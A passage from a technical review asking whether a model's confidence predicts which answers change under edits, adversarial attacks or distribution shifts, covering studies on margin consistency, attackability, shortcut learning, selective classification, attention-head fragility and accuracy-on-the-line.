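Only 2 of those 14 also stood out against paraphrases that changed about as many words. Yang and colleagues note that the paraphrase test was also more demanding in other ways, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole drop. In another experiment, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to medical exam questions, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%.

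The right comparison depends on the claim. Saying that uncertainty predicts sensitivity to a patient's gender requires showing that changing the gender alters answers more often than an ordinary rewording does. Warning a user that an answer is fragile only requires showing that the edit alters answers more often than a repeat run does, because a user who gets a wrong diagnosis after changing one word won't care whether changing another word would have had the same effect.

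### What a sound test needs

A study that samples a model's answers needs a repeat run on the unperturbed inputs. The researchers can then report how many correct answers flipped in the repeat and how many flipped after the perturbation, and test whether uncertainty predicts the difference. Without this comparison, they may only show that uncertain answers vary from one sample to the next.

They should also keep the trials used to compute the uncertainty score separate from those used to determine the outcome. The medical study largely does this. After selecting the initially correct answers, it uses only the new responses to determine which ones flipped. However, it doesn't include the repeat run as a control.

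These two requirements matter much less when researchers read the probabilities directly, as Yu and colleagues did with misspelled French, because the probabilities hardly vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues also read probabilities directly in some small local models. In one of those models, the changes caused by different kinds of irrelevant text had an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5.4's sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling noise, though the local model also had easier questions and shorter passages.

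Every study should report results separately for initially correct answers, since answers that were already wrong can't become failures. It should also report the share of correct answers that flipped alongside any AUPRC. A sampled study should add the share that flipped in the repeat run, because a perturbation that flips 12% of correct answers has had little effect if 10% flip without it.

Researchers also need to choose their thresholds on different data from the data they use to report results. Using the same trials to pick the most extreme cases and to measure them exaggerates the result, as Zhang and colleagues found with their worst-tail measure. GPT-5.4 appeared to lose 36.8 points on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, but the loss was 29.0 points when they used half of the trials to pick the questions and the other half to measure it. Trying eight uncertainty scores, or many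 cut-offs, and reporting the best one on the answers used to choose it exaggerates results in the same way. Yu and colleagues divided their test answers into quarters without searching for the best cut-off, so this should hardly affect their flip rates. But a user who receives one question at a time can't sort it into a quarter, and needs a fixed margin chosen in advance.

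## Does confidence reveal which answers an attacker can change?

In image classifiers trained to resist attacks, confidence predicts which answers an attacker can flip, where a flip is any change of answer. In nearly all those tested, the logit margin separates these answers from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.93. In ordinary classifiers, an attacker can flip almost every answer, confident or not, so there is little to predict.

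### Random noise and a deliberate search

Typos and blur occur regardless of how they affect the model, while an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. For images, it is easy to calculate how much difference this search makes.

Suppose a classifier reads a small colour photograph as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and its answer has a logit margin of 4.4. Suppose too that raising any one of these numbers moves the margin by 0.05 times the increase, up for some numbers and down for others. Now suppose every number changes by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and hard to see. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 0.09. If an attacker chooses each direction to lower the margin, the effects add up to 4.8, which is more than the original margin, so the answer changes.

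A model can keep its answer under almost every random change of a given size and still change it under one of the same size that an attacker chooses. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares two inputs. The model keeps its answer on 99% of small changes to the first input and on only 1% of small changes to the second. Average-case robustness measures this share, so it distinguishes the two inputs. A worst-case test fails both, because each has at least one small change that flips the answer.

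### Distance to the decision boundary

The worst case depends on how far the input is from the decision boundary, where the top two answers tie. This distance is the size of the smallest change that flips the answer:

$$d(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \text{the answer to } x+\delta \text{ differs from the answer to } x\}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\delta$ is the change. Most of the studies below measure the size of $\delta$ as the largest change to any one number in the image. An attacker limited to 8/255 can then flip the answer if the distance is 8/255 or less.

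The logit margin is a gap between outputs, so a large margin doesn't have to mean that the input is far from the decision boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that for a linear classifier with two classes, this distance is exactly a normalized margin. If distance is measured by the largest change to any one input feature, it equals the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the margin's slopes.

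| | Logit margin | Sum of slopes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answer | 4.4 | 154 | 7.3/255 |
| Hesitant answer on an image with slopes a tenth as steep | 0.6 | 15.4 | 10/255 |

An attacker with a limit of 8/255 could flip the more confident answer but not the less confident one. In a deep network, the slopes change as the input moves, so dividing the margin by the slope at the original image only approximates the distance needed to change the answer. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves that the robustness radius of such networks depends on the ratio of the margin to a local upper bound on the slope.

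Nobody can calculate the exact distance for a large network in reasonable time, so researchers bound it from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound, equal to the size of the change it used, and a robustness certificate gives a conservative lower bound, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains. Certificates can require a lot of computation, whereas the logit margin comes directly from the outputs the model already computes to give its answer. One popular certification method classifies many noisy copies of each image and certifies the majority answer. According to *RRISE* (2026), this method has used up to 100,000 copies per image, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images.

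### When the margin can stand in for the distance

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every limit on how much an attacker can change an input, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates vulnerable inputs from robust ones.

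Three invented images show what goes wrong without it.

| Image | Logit margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/255 |
| B | 3 | 6/255 |
| C | 2 | 10/255 |

If the attacker's limit is 4/255, only A is vulnerable, and a threshold of 1.5 works. If the limit is 8/255, A and B are vulnerable, but any threshold high enough to flag B also flags C. The same problem arises whenever two images are in opposite orders by logit margin and by distance from the boundary, and the limit falls between their distances. If the orders agree, the logit margin of the vulnerable image farthest from the boundary works as the threshold, because every other vulnerable image has a margin at or below it and every robust image has a larger one.

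Real models are only approximately margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation to measure how close they come. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the three images, the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.

The researchers tested 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 13 CIFAR-100 classifiers that had been through adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly classify training images that have been altered by an attack. For each of 10,000 test images, they ran an attack that searches for the nearest point on the model's decision boundary. This gives only an upper bound on the distance, but a separate suite of attacks produced similar estimates of how many images each model would still classify correctly under attack. The estimates differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10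 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

The detection scores are for an attacker with a limit of 8/255. The last column shows how many robust images a user would wrongly flag with a threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Models | Score | Rank correlation with distance | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 models | logit margin | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
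| 13 CIFAR-100 models | logit margin | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| DI0 (CIFAR-10) | logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DI0 (CIFAR-10) | learned substitute | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| XU80 (CIFAR-10) | logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| XU80 (CIFAR-10) | learned substitute | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

(In the paper's text, the highest correlation is 0.86.) These results are much stronger than those for ordinary edits in the earlier sections. They were also strong on five ImageNet models, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.78 and AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96.

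DI0 and XU80 are the exceptions, and low robustness doesn't explain them. XU80 classified 64% of images correctly under attack, more than all but two of the other CIFAR-10 models. Both exceptions were trained with methods that try to increase distances in input space directly. This may help explain the weak relationship, but Ngnawé and colleagues don't establish the cause.

For these two models, the researchers used 5,000 training images, whose distances they had measured by attack, to train a small network that took the classifier's internal features as input and predicted the distance. It predicted distance much better than the logit margin did, so the features contained information about distance that the margin had lost.

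Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when a network's features preserve the distances between nearby images, up to a constant factor. In the linear example, the slopes would be about equally steep for every image, so dividing the logit margins by them wouldn't change their order. They found that feature distances correlated with both input distances and logit margins, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

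One problem with using these results to predict failures is that the tests include images the model got wrong before any attack, which can inflate the AUROC. The least accurate CIFAR-100 model was right on only 54% of images.

The second is that every model needs its own threshold. The threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable images was 1.2 for one CIFAR-10 model and 11.0 for another. A user therefore has to attack a few images to set the threshold. With about 300 attacked images, Ngnawé and colleagues could estimate most CIFAR-10 models' accuracy under attack to within about two percentage points on average.

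### Ordinary models have almost no safe answers

Few models in everyday use are adversarially trained. Kalita and Singh attacked four ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and changed 98% of their answers with perturbations limited to 4/255, and 100% with a limit of 8/255. When every answer changes, there are no stable answers to compare with the changed ones, so AUROC is undefined. Ngnawé and colleagues exclude models without adversarial training for this reason.

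An attacker has to change some inputs more than others to change the model's answer, and a confidence score could rank inputs by how much change they need. Raina and Gales call the size of the smallest change that works an input's attackability, and they tested whether confidence predicts it in ordinary models.

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) used four image classifiers on each of the two CIFAR datasets. They called an image attackable if a change below 0.05 flipped the answer and robust if it took a change above 0.39. For each of three classifiers, they trained a small network on its internal features to tell attackable images from the rest, then averaged the three networks' outputs. They tested this detector on new images and on the fourth classifier, which it had never had access to. They compared it with the fourth classifier's own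 confidence and with the average confidence of the other three.

Raina and Gales repeated the design for text in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), using four language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and tweets by emotion. The attack replaced words with near-synonyms, and the researchers measured the size of a change by how far it moved the text's embeddings.

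The scores are F1 scores for detecting either attackable or robust inputs. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that are truly of the target type with the share of all inputs of that type that get flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Inputs to find | Target model's own confidence | Other models' confidence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
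| Attackable, film reviews | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 |
| Attackable, tweets | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Robust, film reviews | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.476 |
| Robust, tweets | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.220 |

The detector outperformed confidence everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where confidence was slightly better at finding attackable images and clearly better at finding robust ones. Raina and Gales built the detector to find inputs that are attackable, or robust, in all four models, and it did best at this. For CIFAR-100 images that were robust in every model, it scored 0.565, compared with 0.026 for the target model's confidence. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is "an inadequate proxy for measuring sample distance to a decision boundary".

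F1 can be well above zero even when a confidence measure does little to identify attackable inputs. If a share $p$ of the inputs is attackable, flagging every input gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.46 when $p$ is 30%. Raina and Gales report each method's F1 at its best threshold, so no method can score below this minimum. On tweets, both confidence measures had an F1 of 0.457, which suggests that neither did better than flagging everything. The CIFAR-100 F1 of 0.845 may also be close to its minimum, which would be 0.845 if 73% of the images were attackable.

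The results also depend on the attack. The image results above come from a single-step attack, which can miss smaller changes that would work. When the researchers measured attackability with a stronger, multi-step attack, the detector did beat the target model's confidence at finding attackable CIFAR-10 images, by 0.797 to 0.694.

Changing the attack made more difference for text than for images. When Raina and Gales used a different word-replacement attack to decide which inputs were attackable in all four models, all three methods scored 0.555 on film reviews, so the detector no longer had an advantage. The two text attacks gave very different rankings of which inputs were easy to change, with rank correlations below 0.2, while the two image attacks had correlations of at least 0.84.

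The text attacks differ in which words they may replace and with what, so one attack can easily succeed on a review where another fails. Each of four attacks changed between 61% and 85% of a model's correct answers on film reviews, but 96% to 98% of those answers changed under at least one of the four. A confidence score could at best predict which answers a particular attack can change, and a user rarely knows which attack to expect.

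### Do the two results conflict?

Confidence does not reliably reveal which answers an attacker can change. Ngnawé and colleagues show that in most adversarially trained image classifiers, the logit margin tracks how much an input must change before the model's answer changes. Raina and Gales show that the top probability tracks this poorly in several ordinary models. These findings are compatible because neither is a claim about all models.

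Like the other team, Ngnawé and colleagues did better with a small network trained on internal features when the margin tracked distance badly, as in DI0 and XU80. A fair comparison would test the detector and the logit margin on the same adversarially trained models, with the same attack and metric. Neither team ran this comparison, and Ngnawé and colleagues tested only images, so we don't know whether adversarial training would make a language model's margins as informative.

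The disagreement matters in practice because attacking every training image takes a lot of computation. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier methods that choose which images to attack by their logit margin, loss or entropy. On CIFAR-10, Raina and Gales found that choosing images with their detector gave a more robust model than choosing them by entropy, at every share of the data they tried. Attacking 40% of the images was enough for competitive gains.

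### Confidence and random noise

A score that ignores the slopes could also be a poor guide to random noise. For a linear model with two classes and normally distributed noise, the chance that an answer survives is

$$p_{\text{robust}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{margin}}{\sigma\,\lVert\text{slopes}\rVert}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\lVert\text{slopes}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The margin again matters only relative to the slopes. The softmax probability doesn't use the slopes at all, so it can match this quantity only in special cases, such as when they are equally steep for every rival class.

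Han and colleagues extended the formula to many classes and to neural networks, using the slopes at the original image. They checked it against 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On one classifier, testing the copies took 20 minutes for 50 images, while the formula took two seconds. The formula also estimated robustness to noise more accurately than the softmax probability did. Because it needs no perturbed inputs, anyone with access to the model's internals could use it as a baseline score instead of confidence.

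Han and colleagues found no strong correlation between softmax probability and robustness to noise in an ordinary CIFAR classifier. The correlation was stronger in models trained to have gentler slopes, but it was still mild even in the most robust ones. In the results on attacks, confidence was also a better predictor in models trained for robustness.

Their most striking comparison is less convincing. They took the 25 most and 25 least robust CIFAR-10 images in each class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart, which it did with 92% accuracy. When they formed the groups by softmax probability instead, accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each accuracy comes from 50 test images. The test also measures whether the two groups look different, not whether low confidence predicts which answers will flip. Images with low robustness to noise often showed an object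 in a colour similar to its background, a pattern a small network could easily learn.

### An attacker can also change the confidence

A baseline confidence score is trustworthy only if the attacker hasn't already altered the first input. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to images that left a model's answers the same but lowered its confidence in correct ones and raised it in wrong ones. In every combination of four models and three question sets, the typical confidence score ranked correct answers above wrong ones before the changes and below them afterward.

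An attacker may not care whether the answer is right. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) considers attackers who want to make a model useless to the people or software relying on it. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a medical system that uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis, and an attacker who raises that uncertainty without knowing the right diagnosis. Detecting inputs that someone has already altered is a separate task from predicting which unaltered inputs are vulnerable, and needs different methods.

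## Why do some confident answers fail anyway?

A model's confidence measures how strongly it favours an answer, not what the answer depends on. If a change to the input removes the evidence behind a confident answer, that answer can change while less confident ones stay the same. Other confident answers fail because they were already wrong before the input changed.

### One score, two possible changes

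Suppose a classifier tells waterbirds from landbirds by adding evidence from the bird's shape to evidence from the background. A positive total means "waterbird", and the size of the total is the logit margin. Both of these invented photographs show waterbirds.

| Photograph | Shape evidence | Background evidence | Margin now | If the background becomes land | If something hides the bill and feet (shape evidence −1) |
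|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull against plain sky | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Duck on open sea | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 2 |

The classifier labels both the duck and the gull correctly and is more confident about the duck. Putting the birds on a land background changes only the duck's label, and hiding their bills and feet changes only the gull's. Based on the margin, the gull's label should be more likely to change, which is correct when the bill and feet are hidden but backwards when the background changes.

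No score calculated from the original photographs can correctly predict the failures under both changes, because it ranks the two birds in the same order whichever change occurs. If one change makes some of the correct answers wrong and another makes exactly the rest wrong, a score with an AUROC of 0.8 for predicting the first set of failures has an AUROC of 0.2 for the second.

We can predict which answers will fail if we know which change is coming. If the background will change to land, for example, we can rank the photographs by shape evidence alone, which is 4 for the gull and 2 for the duck. So predicting flips always requires an assumption about the shift, even if nobody states it. People who rely on the margin assume that displacements are small, similar across inputs and without a common direction. Misspelled French seems to fit that assumption fairly well, but a new background may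 not.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's accuracy on a new population requires an assumption, even when unlabelled inputs from that population are available. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guarantees for prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the right one.

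An answer can also become wrong even if it stays the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs look the same but random errors corrupt the labels. Similarly, a revised definition of a disease could make a model's answer for a scan wrong, even though the model would still give the same answer. No measure of the answer's stability could predict this failure.

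### Confidence that comes from a shortcut

The duck's label depends on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem to show how shortcuts produce confident errors. Each example has two features. The first alone determines the label, but the second matches the label in most of the training data.

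The classifier they trained relied on both features, so it was wrong across a large region where the features disagreed. Much of that region was far from the decision boundary, where confidence is high. The classifier was already right about many of the uncertain points near the boundary. The researchers illustrate the same problem with a Bayesian model, which accounts for uncertainty about its parameters, so a more sophisticated uncertainty score doesn't necessarily solve it.

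Ordinary tests can miss a shortcut because it works on ordinary data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes classifiers that were highly accurate on training and validation data while relying on a confounding feature. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes sets of models that did about equally well on ordinary data but behaved differently when the data shifted.

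Shortcuts can also make confidence thresholds backfire. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The paper used five datasets with known shortcuts and grouped the examples by correct label and shortcut, so waterbirds on land, for instance, formed one group. The table shows the results for the group with the lowest accuracy as the threshold rose.

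| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | fell |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | chest tube or other device | rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | mention of Christianity | rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
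| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words | rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so a user who looked only at the average would think the threshold was working. Even on MultiNLI, the worst group gained much less than the others. When the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

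Jones and colleagues explain the pattern by scoring each answer by its confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. If the scores follow a symmetric distribution of a common kind, such as the normal, raising the confidence threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate in a group that is right more than half the time and less accurate in a group that is right less than half the time. The two invented groups below have scores with a standard deviation of 1.

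| Mean of the signed confidence | Accuracy when the model answers everything | Accuracy when it answers only with confidence above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

In the second group, the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The worst group in CelebA had an accuracy below 50%, so its decline fits this explanation.

These results measure existing errors rather than failures after a change, since the images of waterbirds on land aren't edited copies of the images at sea. Correct answers that would fail after a change are more likely to be in the groups where the shortcut works. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can use the tube to make a correct and confident diagnosis. The model might give the opposite answer on an X-ray of the same patient before treatment. Jones and colleagues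 didn't test such pairs, but their results show why high confidence on the X-ray with the tube would be weak evidence that the model would be right on the one without it.

Jones and colleagues got similar results with a different uncertainty score, Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. When they trained the model to do well on its worst group, raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group. But this training requires labels that identify the groups, and so some idea of which correlation might break. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues use weaker information, such as the camera or region an image came from. They average uncertainty over each source and collect labels from the sources with the highest averages, which improved accuracy in the worst group.

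Comparing several models may reveal a shortcut that is not apparent from one model's confidence. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes, with colours that gave away the class in some or all of the images. They then tested the networks on the digit 0, which none had seen. With strong colour shortcuts, the networks often disagreed even though each was almost fully confident. Without shortcuts, disagreement varied much more from image to image.

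But when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel present in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues note that networks may not disagree if they all learn the same shortcut. They also measured disagreement on unfamiliar images. Disagreement can predict which answers will flip only if it appears on ordinary images, where the shortcut still gives every network the right answer.

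One could also measure in advance how heavily a model depends on one feature. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, associates heavy dependence with failed uncertainty guarantees when that feature shifts. The measurement would indicate a risk only from shifts that affect that feature.

### Wrong from the start and hard to move

A stable answer can still be wrong. On the retinal scans in Kalita and Singh's experiments, one pretrained network was right only 62.9% of the time, yet it kept its answer in 91.3% of the perturbation trials. One of the six perturbations, a two-degree rotation, left these small scans unchanged. Under the other five, the answer changed about 10.4% of the time. Even if only wrong answers had changed, the network would have kept its wrong answers at least 72% of the time under those five perturbations.

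Such answers still matter even though they aren't fragile, because a user might see that an answer stays the same after blurring and JPEG compression and take this as a sign that it is right.

Part of the explanation is how common each diagnosis was. Normal scans made up 47.2% of the training data, and scans with drusen (small deposits under the retina) only 8.0%. In the test data, each of the four diagnoses made up 25%. The network recognised just 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

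Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding a fixed amount to each class's logit:

$$z_i^{\text{corrected}} = z_i + \ln\frac{\text{share of class } i \text{ in the test data}}{\text{share of class } i \text{ in the training data}}$$

This adds 1.14 to the drusen score and subtracts 0.64 from the normal score, so drusen gains about 1.8 on normal in every scan. A wrong "normal" answer can change to "drusen" if normal led drusen by less than 1.8, but it stays wrong if the lead was larger.

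The correction's effect was measured by the gap between accuracy and a consistency score, which averages perturbation consistency with the steadiness of the model's confidence. The gap is negative when consistency exceeds accuracy, so a large negative gap means that many answers are stable but wrong. Over 33 runs on the retinal scans, the correction narrowed the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53%.

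They also produced the effect deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from a training set of small photographs. The model then recognised 9% of the birds and cats, but its answers on them still stayed the same under 82% of the perturbations. The gap widened from −0.060 to −0.175, and the same correction brought it back to −0.083, reversing 80% of the increase.

The correction explains less of the gap on the retinal scans, and Kalita and Singh don't know what causes the rest. Their results don't support their suspicion that the cause was using networks pretrained on everyday photographs, which might be poorly suited to retinas. A network trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206, and its gap was slightly larger than a pretrained network's when they compared the two at equal accuracy.

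Confidence still detected errors on these scans, with an average AUROC of 0.78 for the convolutional networks, compared with 0.88 on CIFAR-10. But the correction works because it uses the new class frequencies, which aren't in the model's output for any single scan. When Kalita and Singh estimated those frequencies from the unlabelled test scans, the average gap improved only to −0.224, about 15% of the way. So a hospital that knew its own rates of disease could do much better than one that had to estimate them, and neither would need a new uncertainty score.

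Accuracy alone can hide the difference between answers that change easily and answers that don't. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed originally correct and originally wrong answers separately in 13 models under 19 kinds of image corruption. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because wrong answers became correct, even as the probabilities for originally correct answers got worse. A correct answer could also lose much of its probability without changing. The researchers chose questions that were sensitive to corruption, so these changes are probably less common on ordinary questions.

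### Answers that depend on a few attention heads

A language model's probability for an answer doesn't show how many parts of the network support it. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Many heads are redundant, but some answers depend on only a few. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, look for such answers by switching heads off at random, a method they call attention-subnetwork mutual information (ASMI).

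1. Let the model answer normally.
2. Choose one layer, about 60% of the way through the network, and switch off each of its 32 heads with a probability of 15%, so that about five are off at a time.
3. Run the same answer through the altered network and record the probabilities at each token. Repeat this 40 times with different heads off.
4. Measure how much the 40 sets of probabilities disagree, and give less weight to disagreement between similar words such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

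Disagreement here is the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average of each run's entropy. Suppose half the runs give A a probability of 98% and the other half give B 98%. The average is 50% each, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each run has an entropy of 0.10, so the disagreement is 0.59. If every run gave 50% to each, the disagreement would be zero. ASMI is therefore high for answers that are confident in each run but change with the heads.

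Kim and colleagues tested it on questions about a supplied passage (BabiQA, CoQA and SQuAD) and on trivia questions with no passage (TriviaQA). Among confident answers on BabiQA, 31% of the fragile ones were wrong, compared with 10% of the robust ones. In one case, the model confidently answered "bedroom", but a minority of the altered networks gave the correct answer, "garden".

They also took the more confident half of a small model's answers and discarded half of those, using either ASMI or ordinary entropy to decide which.

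| Questions | Wrong among the confident half | Wrong after filtering by ASMI | Wrong after filtering by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (passage) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA (passage) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

ASMI detected errors better than entropy when the answer came from the passage and slightly worse when the model had to recall it. Kim and colleagues had predicted this, because models seem to store facts mostly outside the attention heads. Even with a passage, ASMI added only modest information to ordinary confidence and entropy. After they removed what those measures could explain, ASMI detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six tests. On BabiQA, it was almost no help in detecting errors by Llama-2-7B, whose answers hardly changed when they switched heads off.

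ASMI perturbs the model, not the input, so it counts as a baseline uncertainty score. Kim and colleagues used it to detect existing errors. On BabiQA, 69% of the confident but fragile answers were correct, and these are the ones that matter for predicting flips. The experiment didn't test whether they flip more often than the robust ones when someone edits the passage. If they do, ASMI could find fragile predictions that confidence scores don't identify.

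A better score is more likely to help here than with a shortcut, because the weakness can show up on the unperturbed input. How much it helps would still depend on the edit, since an answer that relies on a few heads is at risk only if the edit disrupts the information those heads carry.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Language models sometimes switch from a reliably correct answer to a confidently wrong one after a harmless change to the prompt. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once by always taking the most probable token and five times by sampling. They then put a short paragraph before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are preparing for a test, and the text contains a few small mistakes.

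The researchers measured the model's certainty in the answers that became wrong, using the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For between 10% and 40% of these errors, certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The problem was worse in models trained to follow instructions. With the child's paragraph, about 20% of the errors by the basic version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those by the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9.

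Agreement among the six original answers couldn't have predicted any of these flips from correct to wrong, because all six agreed on every question. A finer score might have predicted some of them. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model look surer than it is. If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this temperature raises the first to 0.84, and the model would give that answer in all five samples on 43% of such questions. Some of the selected questions may therefore have had quite small margins between the top two answers. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty only after adding the paragraph, so their results don't show how confident the models had been beforehand.

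The confident errors also recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral, 28% of the trivia questions that produced a confident error with either paragraph did so with both, compared with about 5% for random selections of errors. This suggests that a better score might detect some of these errors. ASMI may not be that score, since these questions also come without a passage.

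A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models still had the correct information when they made such errors. Adjusting a model's internal activations reduced errors by up to 22% on questions it could otherwise answer, but by less than 8% on questions it couldn't. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the activations to detect the confident errors, and these did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods. So the activations contain some information that ordinary confidence misses, although the gain was small. The language models date from 2024 and have 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the rates may differ in current ones.

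Those classifiers look for errors in the model's response to the altered prompt. Predicting flips would require training them on the original questions, each labeled by whether its answer later changed. To create those labels, someone would first have to choose which paragraphs to add, and a classifier trained on flips caused by a child's plea for help might not predict those caused by a lawyer's email.

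## Can scores on ordinary data predict how far a whole model will degrade?

Scores on ordinary data don't reliably predict how far a whole model will degrade. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary data often predicts which models will be most accurate after a shift, but not how much accuracy each will lose. Consistency and calibration scores from ordinary data have added little to that prediction.

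### Ranking answers and comparing models

Suppose two models give the same confidences on 1,000 correct answers each. A shift flips the 10 least confident answers of one model and the 300 least confident of the other. In both models, confidence perfectly predicts which answers flip, with an AUROC of 1, but it doesn't predict that 30 times as many will flip in the second model. The models differ in how far the shift moves their logits, which confidence on ordinary inputs doesn't measure.

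A score can also predict which models will lose the most accuracy without predicting which of their answers will fail. If we replaced the confidence in each answer with the model's average confidence, the new score might rank a group of models perfectly by how much accuracy they lose. But its AUROC within each model would be 0.5, because every answer would have the same score.

### Accuracy on the line

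A model's accuracy before a shift is a simple baseline for any score meant to predict its accuracy afterwards. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies often fell almost exactly on a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

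| Task | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | a newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | the same photographs with fog added | 0.990 | 790 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | a newly collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | new camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
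| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | new camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The line is straightest on a stretched scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + b$$

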